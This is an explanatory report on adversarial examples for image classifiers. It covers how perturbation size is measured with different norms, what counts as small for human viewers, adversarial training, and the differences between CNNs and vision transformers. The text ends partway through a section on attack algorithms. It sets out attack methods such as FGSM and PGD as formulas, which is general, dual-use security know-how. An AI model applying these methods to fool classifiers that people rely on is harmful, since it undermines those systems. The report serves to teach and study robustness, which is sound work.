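# How the size of an adversarial perturbation affects attention and robustness in image classifiers

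## Adversarial examples, two kinds of classifier, and three meanings of attention

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "tabby cat", "school bus" or "ostrich". An adversarial example is a picture that someone has slightly altered to make the classifier return a wrong label. The alteration, called the adversarial perturbation, is often too faint for a person to notice. Researchers have studied adversarial examples intensively since 2013, partly because attackers could use them against systems that people rely on, and partly because the errors they cause are so unlike human ones. The size of the perturbation matters for nearly every question in the field, but its effect depends on the kind of classifier, its training and what the attacker knows.

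### From pixels to a wrong label

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. A colour photograph 224 pixels wide and 224 pixels high becomes 150,528 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The classifiers discussed here are neural networks, which pass this list through a series of layers. Each layer does arithmetic on the previous layer's output, using adjustable constants called weights. The result is one number for each label, called the class score. A last step, called softmax, usually converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The network predicts the label with the highest score.

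The loss is a single number that measures how badly the prediction fits the correct label. It is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. If the picture is a cat and the network assigns "cat" a probability of 90%, the loss is about 0.1; at 1% it is about 4.6. Training changes the weights a little at a time in the direction that lowers the loss. That direction comes from the gradient, which gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight were increased.

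An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels instead. This gradient shows how quickly the loss would change with each of the 150,528 pixel values. Shifting every value slightly in the direction that increases the loss raises it, often enough to change the predicted label.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered an explanation for why a small perturbation can be enough to change a classifier's output. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m. If every value shifts by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the score rises by ε × m × n. No pixel changes by more than ε, but the change in the score grows with the number of pixels. Real networks are not plain weighted sums, but Goodfellow and his co-authors argued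 that they are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen. By shifting a photograph's pixel values by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, they changed the label it received from GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time.

Random noise has no such effect, because its pushes mostly cancel out. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) compared the two on handwritten digits. Noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits still left 51% of them correctly classified, while adversarial perturbations about one sixteenth as large left none. A computed perturbation can therefore do harm at a size where random noise does little, so a network's tolerance of noise is poor evidence about its tolerance of attack.

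The same paper named adversarial examples and defined them formally. For a picture x and a chosen wrong label, the problem is to find the smallest perturbation r such that the classifier gives x + r that label and all pixel values stay in the legal range. The paper's method could only approximate r, but the approximation was good enough to make AlexNet, then the best-known image network, label a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich".

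NIST (2025), the US standards institute, credits the discovery of an effective method to both this group and a second one working independently in the same year. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, a 2013 paper that they put online four years later, attacked detectors of malicious PDF files as well as digit classifiers. (Spam filters had faced a simpler version of the problem by 2004.) They limited how far an altered file could be from the original, then raised that limit to see how each classifier performed as the attacker gained freedom. Plots of accuracy against perturbation size use the same idea. Research on the subject continues, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) argues the claim in its title.

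### What the attacker knows

Computing the gradient with respect to the pixels requires the weights. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the weights and everything else about the system. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to submit pictures and read the answers. NIST calls the conditions between these two gray-box. Black-box attacks are closer to what a stranger could do to a commercial service, but researchers usually test with white-box attacks because they want to find the worst case.

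A black-box attacker can also train a substitute network and attack that, and the resulting adversarial examples often fool the real target too. When Szegedy and colleagues swapped adversarial digits between two small networks with different numbers of units, one network misclassified 20.3% of the digits made for the other, and the other misclassified 6.6%. These rates are modest, but larger random noise caused no errors in either network.

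*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) shows how much the attacker's knowledge matters. The researchers used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, to test a network they had trained to resist attack. Every test used the same seven-step attack algorithm and the same perturbation budget (the largest perturbation the attack may use), which was 8 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel value.

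| Where the attack's gradients came from | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 87.3% |
| The network itself (white-box) | 50.0% |
| An independently trained copy (black-box) | 64.2% |
| A copy trained only on unmodified pictures (black-box) | 86.0% |

Anyone who quoted the last row alone would conclude that a perturbation of this size is harmless.

### Two kinds of classifier

A convolutional neural network (CNN) processes a picture with small filters. A filter is a grid of weights, often three pixels by three, that slides across the picture. At each position, the network multiplies the pixel values under the grid by the filter's weights and adds up the results. These sums form a new grid, called a feature map, with large values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Each layer has many filters and so produces many feature maps, which the next layer filters in turn. Because layers also shrink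 the maps, values deeper in the network depend on larger areas of the picture. One of the networks that Mądry and colleagues used on digits had only two such layers, with 32 and 64 filters, and a final stage that combined their outputs into class scores. ResNets, the CNNs used most often in comparisons, stack dozens of these layers.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer (ViT), which first cuts a picture into square patches. In this design, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 patches, 16 pixels on a side. The network turns each patch into a vector (768 numbers in the "Base" version) and adds a code for the patch's position. The result is called a token. An additional classification token corresponds to no patch. All 197 tokens then pass through a stack of layers (12 in the Base version), each with two parts. A self-attention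 block lets every token draw information from every other token, and a feed-forward block then processes each token separately. Each block adds its output to the tokens it received instead of replacing them. After the last layer, the network computes the class scores from the classification token alone.

In both designs, a layer's activations are its internal representation of the picture. A ViT layer produces one vector per token, so an investigator can easily compare these vectors for a clean picture and its perturbed version.

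The main structural difference between CNNs and ViTs is how far across an image a layer can combine information. A CNN has locality built into every layer, while a ViT has almost none built in and must learn which patches belong together. The two families still overlap considerably. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that, even in the lowest layers of a trained ViT, some parts combine information from most of the image, while others draw on nearby areas, much as early CNN layers do. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (Shao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) also includes models that mix the two designs. One feeds feature maps from a ResNet into a ViT, and another, Swin, confines self-attention to local windows.

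### Training against attacks

Standard training uses unmodified pictures. Adversarial training uses pictures that an attack has just perturbed, with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as one formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. For a picture x with correct label y, an attack finds the perturbation δ that maximizes the loss L, choosing only from the set S of perturbations that the budget permits. Training finds the weights θ that minimize the average of this worst-case loss over all pictures, where 𝔼 denotes the average. In practice, the two alternate. The training procedure attacks a batch of pictures using the current weights, adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed batch, and repeats this with the next batch. It needs new attacks each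 time because a perturbation that fooled the earlier weights may have no effect on the updated ones.

Adding random noise to the training pictures takes less computation than generating adversarial examples, but Goodfellow and colleagues found that it gave little or no protection against them. Their standard network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial digits. Training on an equal mix of clean and adversarial digits reduced that to 17.9%, while training with random noise of the same size left it at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise.

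Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean pictures. The CIFAR-10 network in the table above reached 87.3% on them, while the same design reaches 95.2% after standard training. Small networks can fail to learn at all, and some that Mądry's group trained against a strong attack ended up giving every picture the same label, though they could have learned the task with standard training. NIST still counts adversarial training among the most promising defences, with lost accuracy as its known drawback. Shao and colleagues found that the method also works for vision transformers.

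### Three things called attention

Papers on adversarial perturbations often report that an attack "shifts the attention" of a network. The phrase can mean at least three things, and evidence that attention shifted in one sense does not show that it shifted in the others.

Self-attention weights are numbers that a transformer uses to compute its output. For each image, every self-attention block produces tables of these weights, and each entry sets how much one token draws on another. ViT-Base has 12 tables in each of its 12 layers, or 144 per image. Changing these entries changes the inputs to all later computations. An ordinary CNN has no such tables.

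An investigator computes a saliency map after the classifier has made its prediction, so the map has no effect on that prediction. The simplest kind shows where the gradient of one class score with respect to the pixels is large. Grad-CAM, a popular alternative, uses gradients to weight the feature maps of an inner layer, which gives a smoother and coarser picture. Both methods work on CNNs, and people have adapted them to ViTs.

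People also say loosely that a model "looks at" part of an image, such as a cat's ears or the sofa behind the cat. They draw this interpretation from either kind of evidence. Dosovitskiy and colleagues went in a single sentence from pictures of self-attention weights to the statement that their model attends to regions relevant for classification. This is a causal claim that one region, rather than another, produced the label. Supporting it requires changing the image, for instance by covering regions and observing how the class scores change.

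Research papers also mix the meanings of "attention". In *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images*, Kotyan and Vargas (2021) studied a ResNet, which has no self-attention weights. The "attention" in the title refers to their saliency maps and Grad-CAM results. The table of models in Shao's paper lists "Squeeze-and-Excitation" under "Attention" for one CNN. That mechanism turns whole feature maps up or down, and it has little in common with self-attention, in which patches draw on other patches.

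It is tempting to treat self-attention weights as the privileged kind of evidence, since the network does at least use them. Recent work mostly advises against it:

- *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) traces the doubt to Jain and Wallace, who found that attention weights in language models of an older type often failed to reflect the actual basis of a decision.
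- Attention weights can sometimes be quite different while the output barely moves, according to *Listening makes Vision Clear for VLMs* (2026), a paper on models that handle both images and text.
- In several modern ViTs a few outlier tokens dominate the maps and hide the meaningful regions. For this and other reasons *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) recommends attention maps as qualitative illustrations only.
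- Attention rollout, a common recipe for merging the tables of all layers into one map, has empirical motivation but no theoretical justification, as *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) points out.

Measuring how self-attention weights change under attack is still useful for studying the network's arithmetic, but the result should not be read as a record of what the network "noticed". In the rest of this report, "self-attention weights" and "saliency map" have only the meanings given above, and where a source uses the word "attention", the text states which of the three meanings applies.

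### A larger attack or a larger training budget

"Larger perturbations" is also ambiguous, and confusing its meanings can reverse a conclusion. Suppose someone attacks a photograph of a cat that a trained classifier labels correctly, first with a budget of 2 brightness levels, then 4, 8 and 16. The label stays "cat" at 2 and 4 but becomes "toaster" at 8. She has enlarged the test-time budget while the classifier's weights stayed the same. This can only make the label harder to defend, because every perturbation available at a smaller budget is also available at a larger one.

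Suppose instead that she trains four classifiers of the same design from scratch, using adversarial training with budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16, and attacks the cat photograph with a budget of 8 each time. The four classifiers have different weights, so they may give different class scores, saliency maps and (if they are ViTs) self-attention weights even for the original photograph. The attack may well be less likely to change the label when the training budget is larger. Larger perturbations can therefore make a classifier fail when they are used in the attack, and make it more robust when they are used in training.

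Mądry and colleagues ran the first kind of experiment. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 and another on handwritten digits with a budget of 0.3 (on a scale from 0 to 1), then kept the weights fixed and varied the attack. For attacks within the training budget, accuracy was at least as high as at the full budget. On the digits, it dropped sharply when the attack slightly exceeded the budget. The drop shows where that particular network stops being robust, but finding out how a network trained at 0.4 would have done requires another training run.

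## How the size of a perturbation is measured, and when it counts as small

The size of a perturbation can be interpreted only if the scale of the pixel values is known. Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 0.3 for digits and 8 for CIFAR-10, but on the same pixel scale, the budget for digits is almost ten times as large. Measuring the size also requires a rule for combining thousands of separate pixel changes into one number. Whether that number counts as small is harder to settle because it depends on what people see in the picture.

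### Four norms

A perturbation δ is a list of changes, with one entry for each colour value in the picture. A CIFAR-10 picture, at 32 by 32 pixels, has 3,072 entries. The usual rules for sizing such a list are the ℓp norms:

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{d} |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

Here d is the number of entries. With p = 1, the norm is the sum of the absolute changes. With p = 2, it is the Euclidean length, or ordinary straight-line distance. As p grows, the largest change counts for more and more, and the ℓ∞ norm is simply the largest absolute change. The ℓ0 norm is the number of entries that changed at all. (Strictly speaking it is not a norm, because doubling every change leaves it the same, but the literature calls it one.)

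Suppose a greyscale image has four pixels. One attacker changes their brightness by 3, −4, 0 and 12 levels, and another raises all four by 6.

| Norm | Changes of 3, −4, 0, 12 | Changes of 6, 6, 6, 6 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 3 | 4 |
| ℓ1 | 3 + 4 + 0 + 12 = 19 | 24 |
| ℓ2 | √(9 + 16 + 0 + 144) = 13 | √144 = 12 |
| ℓ∞ | 12 | 6 |

The uneven attack is larger than the even one under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ but smaller under ℓ0 and ℓ1. The pictures provide no basis for deciding which norm is correct.

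The choice of norm also affects what attacks look like. Under an ℓ∞ limit, changing one entry doesn't reduce how much the attacker can change the others, so the result is usually faint noise over the whole picture. Under an ℓ0 limit, the attacker can change only a few entries, but can change each as far as the pixel range allows. Patch attacks, which can change the pixels in one small region by any amount, are similar. An ℓ2 limit allows anything between these extremes.

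*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) points out that RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, has leaderboards only for ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Part of the reason is that standard attack algorithms need a quick way to bring an oversized perturbation back within the budget, and most other distance measures lack one.

### Grey levels and normalised units

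An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. One step on that scale is called a grey level, even in a colour picture. Most software divides the values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8 grey levels then becomes 8/255, or about 0.031, and papers use all three forms.

An attack algorithm can change a pixel by a fraction of a grey level, but an ordinary image file stores only whole levels. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) used a budget of 0.08% of the pixel range in some experiments, which is a fifth of a grey level. Rounding to whole levels would erase such a perturbation. Results at that size describe the network's mathematical behaviour, but nobody could carry out the attack with an ordinary image file.

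Most classifiers also normalise their input by subtracting each colour channel's average value and dividing by its standard deviation. The red channel's standard deviation is 0.229 for ImageNet, the large photograph collection on which researchers usually compare classifiers. A change of 8/255 in the red channel of a picture therefore becomes a change of 0.137 in normalised units.

A common mistake is to add the 8/255 after normalisation instead of before it. The change in the picture is then only 8/255 × 0.229, or about 1.8 grey levels. The attack has less than a quarter of its reported strength, and the classifier looks more robust than it is. A reader cannot detect the mistake from the reported budget alone. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by stating that their training strengths were in normalised units, with a standard deviation of about 0.2, and telling readers to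 multiply by 0.2 before comparing them with pixel values.

### From one norm to another

If every entry changes by exactly ε, the ℓ1 norm is ε × d and the ℓ2 norm is ε × √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues wrote the general rule as

$$\epsilon_p = \epsilon_\infty\, d^{1/p}$$

and showed that it keeps the ratio of picture to perturbation the same across norms and picture sizes. With it one can compare the budgets that researchers normally use:

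| Picture | Usual ℓ∞ budget | ℓ2 length if every entry uses it | Usual ℓ2 budget | That ℓ2 budget spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (3,072 entries) | 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.5 | 2.3 grey levels |
| ImageNet at 224 by 224 (150,528 entries) | 4/255 | 6.1 | 3.0 | 2.0 grey levels |

On CIFAR-10 the ℓ∞ budget thus permits perturbations three and a half times as long as the ℓ2 budget does. But an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 can change a single entry by 127 grey levels, about sixteen times what the ℓ∞ budget allows, if the attacker leaves the others unchanged. Each budget permits perturbations that the other forbids, so the ℓ2 budget is not a weaker version of the same test, and a classifier that is robust under one may fail under the other.

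The conversion works fairly well as a rough guide to training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained small CNNs on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ attacks and against ℓ2 attacks at a range of strengths. When they plotted vulnerability against the converted strengths, the two curves nearly coincided. The networks all shared one design, and the test attacks used about 1.3 grey levels, so the agreement may not extend to the larger budgets in the table.

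### Larger pictures

The factor √d is also relevant to image resolution. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a score moves by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of entries. A network's vulnerability would then be proportional to n if m were constant. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues pointed out that m shrinks as n grows, because the standard recipe for a network's starting weights makes them smaller when a unit has more inputs. This keeps signals at roughly the same strength from layer to layer. With n inputs, the average weight is about 1/√n, so the score moves by about ε × √n, which still grows with the number of entries, but more slowly.

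For a square image, √n is proportional to the side length, so going from 32 to 224 pixels per side should multiply the effect of a given per-pixel change by seven. To keep the predicted effect constant, a budget of 8/255 at the lower resolution would have to fall to just over 1/255 at the higher one.

The proof covers fully connected and convolutional networks before training. It does not cover networks with residual connections, such as ResNets, or vision transformers, which did not yet exist. To test trained networks, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained CNNs of nearly the same structure at each size. Copying pixels adds no detail, so the classification task did not change, and accuracy on clean pictures was the same at every size. The gradients still grew in proportion to √d, and the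 networks became more vulnerable.

Adversarial training weakened this dependence on picture size, and strong enough training removed it, but this reduced accuracy somewhat. On the enlarged pictures, the networks behaved as if they had first shrunk them back to 32 by 32. With real high-resolution photographs, however, the extra detail helped. On a 12-class selection from ImageNet at 256 by 256, adversarial training gave a better balance of accuracy and robustness at full size than on shrunken copies.

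Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) proved in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* that a linear classifier tolerates random noise larger than its smallest adversarial perturbation, by a factor that also grows like √d. For digits of 28 by 28 pixels, √d is 28, the same order of magnitude as the sixteenfold gap in the experiment by Szegedy and colleagues, although their networks were not linear.

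An attacker may also be limited to fewer directions than the picture has entries. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) keeps the picture at 224 by 224 but confines the perturbation to subspaces of various dimensions. The attacker's freedom then depends on the dimension of the subspace as well as on ε.

### PSNR and perceptual distances

Engineers who work on image compression usually measure damage by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels, and some comparisons of CNNs and vision transformers state attack strength this way. With the changes in grey levels, it is

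$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 20\,\log_{10}\frac{255}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i \delta_i^2}}$$

If every entry changes by 8 grey levels, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is about 30 dB. Halving the change adds 6 dB, so 4 grey levels give 36 dB and 2 give 42 dB. A larger PSNR means a smaller perturbation, so graphs of robustness against PSNR are easy to read in the wrong direction.

PSNR depends only on the ℓ2 norm and the number of entries, so it is easier than ℓ2 to compare across resolutions but just as insensitive to where the changes fall. For example, turning one black pixel white in a CIFAR-10 picture changes three entries by the full range, which gives an ℓ2 norm of 1.73. Shifting all 3,072 entries by 8 grey levels gives 1.74. Both perturbations have a PSNR of 30 dB, even though the first appears as a white dot and the second as noise across the whole image.

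Other measures are designed to match human vision more closely. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows, so it doesn't account for whether a window contains an eye or a patch of wall. Earth mover's distance is the least work needed to rearrange the brightness of one picture into the other. It treats a slightly shifted edge as a small change, but it also ignores what the picture shows. A deep-feature distance compares the internal representations that a neural network produces for the two pictures. These may capture some of the content, but the network can have adversarial examples of its own.

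### What people notice

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, tested whether these measures match human vision. Participants looked at a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed an arrow key to strengthen a perturbation until the picture became just noticeably different from the original. The study used ten kinds of perturbation, including two from real attacks. Of the 68 recruits, 42 passed the attention checks. If some norm matched human vision, all the just-noticeable perturbations of one photograph would have the same size under that norm.

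Perturbations that people could only just notice differed widely in size. On the panda image, their median ℓ1 size was 1,068,581 grey levels for attack noise and 8,928 for 96 scattered dots. On the cat image, people noticed a change of 12 grey levels in a large central square, but needed a change of 35 in a small rectangle.

No ℓp norm fully matches what people notice, whatever the value of p. Sen and colleagues changed 288 red values of the cat photograph by equal amounts. The median participant noticed a change of 37 levels when the values were around the cat's eyes, but the change had to reach 62 levels when they were at random places. Any ℓp norm gives the two perturbations the same size when the amount is the same. SSIM, earth mover's distance and deep-feature distance also failed to fit the responses. Of the measures they tried, the ℓ3 norm, which is rarely used, was the best approximation.

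The attack noise on the panda changes every entry by the same amount, about 4 grey levels (a total of 1,068,581 over 268,203 entries). That is the usual ImageNet budget, and the median participant could see it. Participants had the advantage of knowing the original and being able to go back to it, while someone who inspects pictures for tampering usually has only the altered one. Still, these results make it hard to claim that perturbations at 8/255, twice that size, are invisible in general.

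A perturbation with a large norm does not always look large. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) reports how often viewers preferred an altered picture, where 0.5 means they had no preference. For a conventional noise attack, this rate fell from 0.497 to 0.332 when the ℓ∞ size rose to about a third of the pixel range. Two methods that altered colours or textures reached similar sizes with statistically insignificant drops of 0.04 or less.

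In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), twenty people picked the five pictures most similar to a given source. They largely agreed with one another, but their ranking differed from the one the ℓ1 norm produced.

### Customary budgets and the distance between classes

Goodfellow and colleagues based the size of their GoogLeNet perturbation on the smallest step in an 8-bit image, but later papers mostly reused one another's numbers. By 2020 the customary ℓ∞ budgets were 0.1 and 0.3 for MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, and 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) listed these values in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* and complained that they knew of no stated reason for any of them.

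In the survey by Sen and colleagues, 27 of 32 papers used pixel norms in their attacks. About half of the 27 did so because other papers had, a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms matched human perception, and the rest gave no justification.

Risse and colleagues proposed to judge a budget by the data. For each picture, they looked for the nearest picture of a different class. These are the smallest distances they found, with pixel values from 0 to 1:

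| Data set | Smallest ℓ∞ distance | Half of it, in grey levels | Smallest ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.88 | 112 | 3.03 |
| Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) | 0.36 | 46 | 2.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.27 | 34 | 3.61 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.27 | 34 | 5.24 |
| German traffic signs | 0.07 | 9 | 0.90 |

If an attacker can change a picture by half the distance between the closest pair of pictures with different labels, no classifier can be right about both under attack. The attacker can reach the average of the two pictures from either one, and any label the classifier gives that average will be wrong for at least one of the originals. Risse and colleagues placed the limit higher, at the full distance, where an attacker can turn one picture into the other.

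For traffic signs this happens at about 9 grey levels, just above the usual budget for CIFAR-10. The 0.3 budget common on MNIST would make no sense for traffic signs. However, a budget just above the limit may force a classifier to make only one error, because the smallest distance comes from a single pair of images.

The norm also affects how large a perturbation is relative to the distance between classes. On CIFAR-10, changing every pixel value by 8/255 covers about a ninth of the smallest distance between classes in ℓ∞ and almost half of it in ℓ2. On MNIST, the ℓ∞ distance is large because the digits are almost pure black and white, so turning one digit into another nearly always means flipping at least one pixel completely, however few pixels change.

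These distances are also only upper bounds on the true minimum. Risse and colleagues used only 10,000 pictures for most data sets, and a larger sample could contain a closer pair. More importantly, people can recognise countless pictures that are in no data set, and some of these may be much closer.

A perturbation far smaller than the ceiling can also fool a classifier. In an example from Fawzi and colleagues, each picture is 5 by 5 pixels and contains a vertical or horizontal line, and the pictures with vertical lines are very slightly brighter overall. A linear classifier can sort them perfectly by total brightness, but it cannot use the direction of the line. If the brightness offset is 0.02 per pixel, pictures of the two classes lie about 2.8 apart in ℓ2, yet a perturbation of length 0.1 changes the classifier's answer. No other linear classifier with perfect accuracy is more robust.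 In a 2 by 2 version of the task, a quadratic classifier can use the direction, and fooling it requires a perturbation that visibly alters the line.

### Perturbations that change the correct label

A prediction that differs from the original label is an error only if that label is still correct for the perturbed image. Researchers usually assume that it is when the perturbation is within the budget. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) checked this assumption on MNIST in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* by looking for perturbations that change the digit people see.

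Their algorithm took a test digit and searched the data for the closest digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts. It then moved the original towards that digit as far as the budget allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in a pixel editor under the same limits. Forty people labelled the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

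| Perturbation | Share of digits with a new label for people |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| ℓ0, about 26 pixels changed on average when successful | 55% |
| ℓ∞ 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| ℓ∞ 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| ℓ∞ 0.4, by hand | 88% |

Neither ℓ∞ budget is safe, even though both are below 0.44, the threshold set at half the smallest MNIST distance that Risse and colleagues found. MNIST digits are centred and tidy, so the dataset lacks the intermediate shapes that people still read easily.

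This problem undermines even mathematical guarantees of robustness. One MNIST classifier was proven to keep the original label for at least 87% of the test digits under any perturbation up to 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues tested it on their 100 automatic examples at that size. It returned the original label for 96% of them, as expected from the proof, but agreed with people on only 63%. On the hand-made examples, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but keeping the original label is often wrong when perturbations are this large.

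Tramèr and colleagues also varied the training budget from 0 to 0.4. Larger budgets made the networks more robust in the usual sense but less likely to agree with people about the altered digits. On the successful examples at 0.3, a network with standard training gave the new human label 33% of the time, while one adversarially trained at 0.3 never did. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had already reported this pattern. Rotating and shifting the training digits reduced the disagreement with people but did not eliminate it.

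Under an ideal measure of distance, every picture would be closer to all pictures with its own label than to any picture with another label. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing such a measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because anyone who had it could label a new picture by copying the label of its nearest known example. A norm only approximates such a measure, and the approximation gets worse as the perturbation budget grows.

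MNIST is unusually simple, but norm-bounded perturbations can also change what people see in photographs. Tramèr and colleagues collected examples from other work. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 16/255 can make a cat look like a shower curtain print, and one of 25/255 reliably misleads people who label CIFAR-10 pictures. They also pasted a pineapple over a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph, a change with an ℓ2 length of 19. Random noise of the same length left the bird perfectly recognisable.

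For CIFAR-10, there is evidence that even the customary budget of 8/255 can change a picture enough that its original label no longer fits. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a network that kept 74% accuracy at this budget, then a record, under AutoAttack, a standard package of four attacks. They then showed people attacked pictures that had fooled the network, and estimated that the original label no longer fits roughly 10% of the attacked data. If so, people too would score only about 90% on this test. Extrapolating from networks of many sizes gave a similar ceiling for machines. The human study was small, and extrapolating that far is unreliable, so the match between the two figures may be partly luck.

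The 10% also depends on which network the attack targets. Bartoldson and colleagues cite an experiment by Elsayed and colleagues in which attacks on networks without adversarial training fooled people only when they had little time to look. Another, by Gaziv and colleagues, found that people are easier to fool when the attack targets an adversarially trained network. A perturbation of 8/255 can therefore change an image's content when it targets a robust classifier, even though one of the same size can be harmless noise when it targets an ordinary classifier. At this budget, some of the answers still counted as errors for the best classifiers are probably correct.

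### Attack size and the features people use

A perturbation that has to be large to fool a classifier might be easier for people to spot or understand. Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Alignment*, examined this on 283 ImageNet classifiers, mostly CNNs and vision transformers from the preceding decade. To estimate the minimal adversarial distance for each classifier on each of 1,000 pictures, they searched for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changed the label. They also measured where the perturbation fell, using ClickMe maps, in which people had marked the parts of each picture that matter for recognising the object, such as an animal's face or a car's wheels.

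The more accurate classifiers needed larger perturbations, with a rank correlation of 0.70 between accuracy and perturbation size. Their perturbations also matched the human maps less well, with a correlation of −0.53 between accuracy and the match. The most accurate model, a vision transformer with 89.6% accuracy, had a match of −0.15, while MixNet-L, a CNN with 79.0% accuracy, had 0.38. Across the whole collection, vision transformers needed larger perturbations than CNNs but matched the human maps less well. So a large perturbation may be plainly visible without changing the monkey's face, in which case a person would see a noisy picture of a monkey.

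Linsley and colleagues improved both measures by adding a term to the training loss that pushes a network's gradients towards the human maps. Attacks on the resulting networks were larger than attacks on ordinary ones and concentrated on the object. This is encouraging, but some of the improvement was to be expected because the training and the test of alignment both used ClickMe maps.

The measured sizes may be too large, because the attack took only three steps within each search and a weak attack tends to overestimate the minimal distance. Each classifier also received pictures in its own preferred format. The most accurate one takes pictures 336 pixels wide, and the same change per pixel has an ℓ2 length 1.5 times as large at that width as at 224. This would favour large recent models, although the correlation with accuracy was just as strong (0.72) when Linsley and colleagues measured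 size by ℓ∞, which does not grow with resolution.

The scale of the published ℓ2 values is harder to determine. Linsley and colleagues report an average attack size of 14.69 for a ResNet-50 with the extra training term and 23.95 for an adversarially trained one, but the search they describe goes no higher than 10. They also say pixel values ran from 0 to 255. On that scale, an ℓ2 size of 14.69 in a 224 by 224 picture would be about 0.04 grey levels per entry, too small for any image file to record. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, it would be almost 10 grey levels per entry, more than twice the usual ImageNet budget. The ranking of the classifiers may well hold despite this uncertainty, but the sizes can't be reliably compared with a budget from another paper.

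## How an attack uses the size it is allowed

Two tests with the same classifier, norm, pixel scale and budget can give very different results, because the budget only limits the size of the perturbation and attacks differ in how well they search within that limit. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) attacked one classifier with two versions of a standard algorithm that differed only in the loss function. The classifier kept 99% accuracy under one version and 0% under the other.

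Four quantities are easy to confuse: the minimal adversarial distance, the budget, the step size and the size actually used. Suppose the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that changes the cat photograph's label has a size of 5 grey levels. This is the minimal adversarial distance, which depends on the classifier and the photograph but not on the attack. An attacker sets a budget of 8 and runs an algorithm that changes each pixel value by 2 levels at a time, which is the step size. The algorithm returns a perturbation of size 8 because it does not minimise the perturbation's size. The size used equals the budget in this case, but it is 3 levels more than was needed to change the label.

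### One step or many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, spends the whole budget in one step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, so every pixel value moves by exactly ε unless it reaches the end of the pixel range first.

If the loss were linear, FGSM would raise it as much as any perturbation within the budget could. A neural network's loss is not linear, so the gradient at the original picture is accurate only nearby, and a long step can jump over a region where the classifier gets the label wrong. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that FGSM was not intended as a strong test and that many defences stop it almost perfectly.

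Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and computes a new gradient before each one:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x_t, y)\big)\Big)$$

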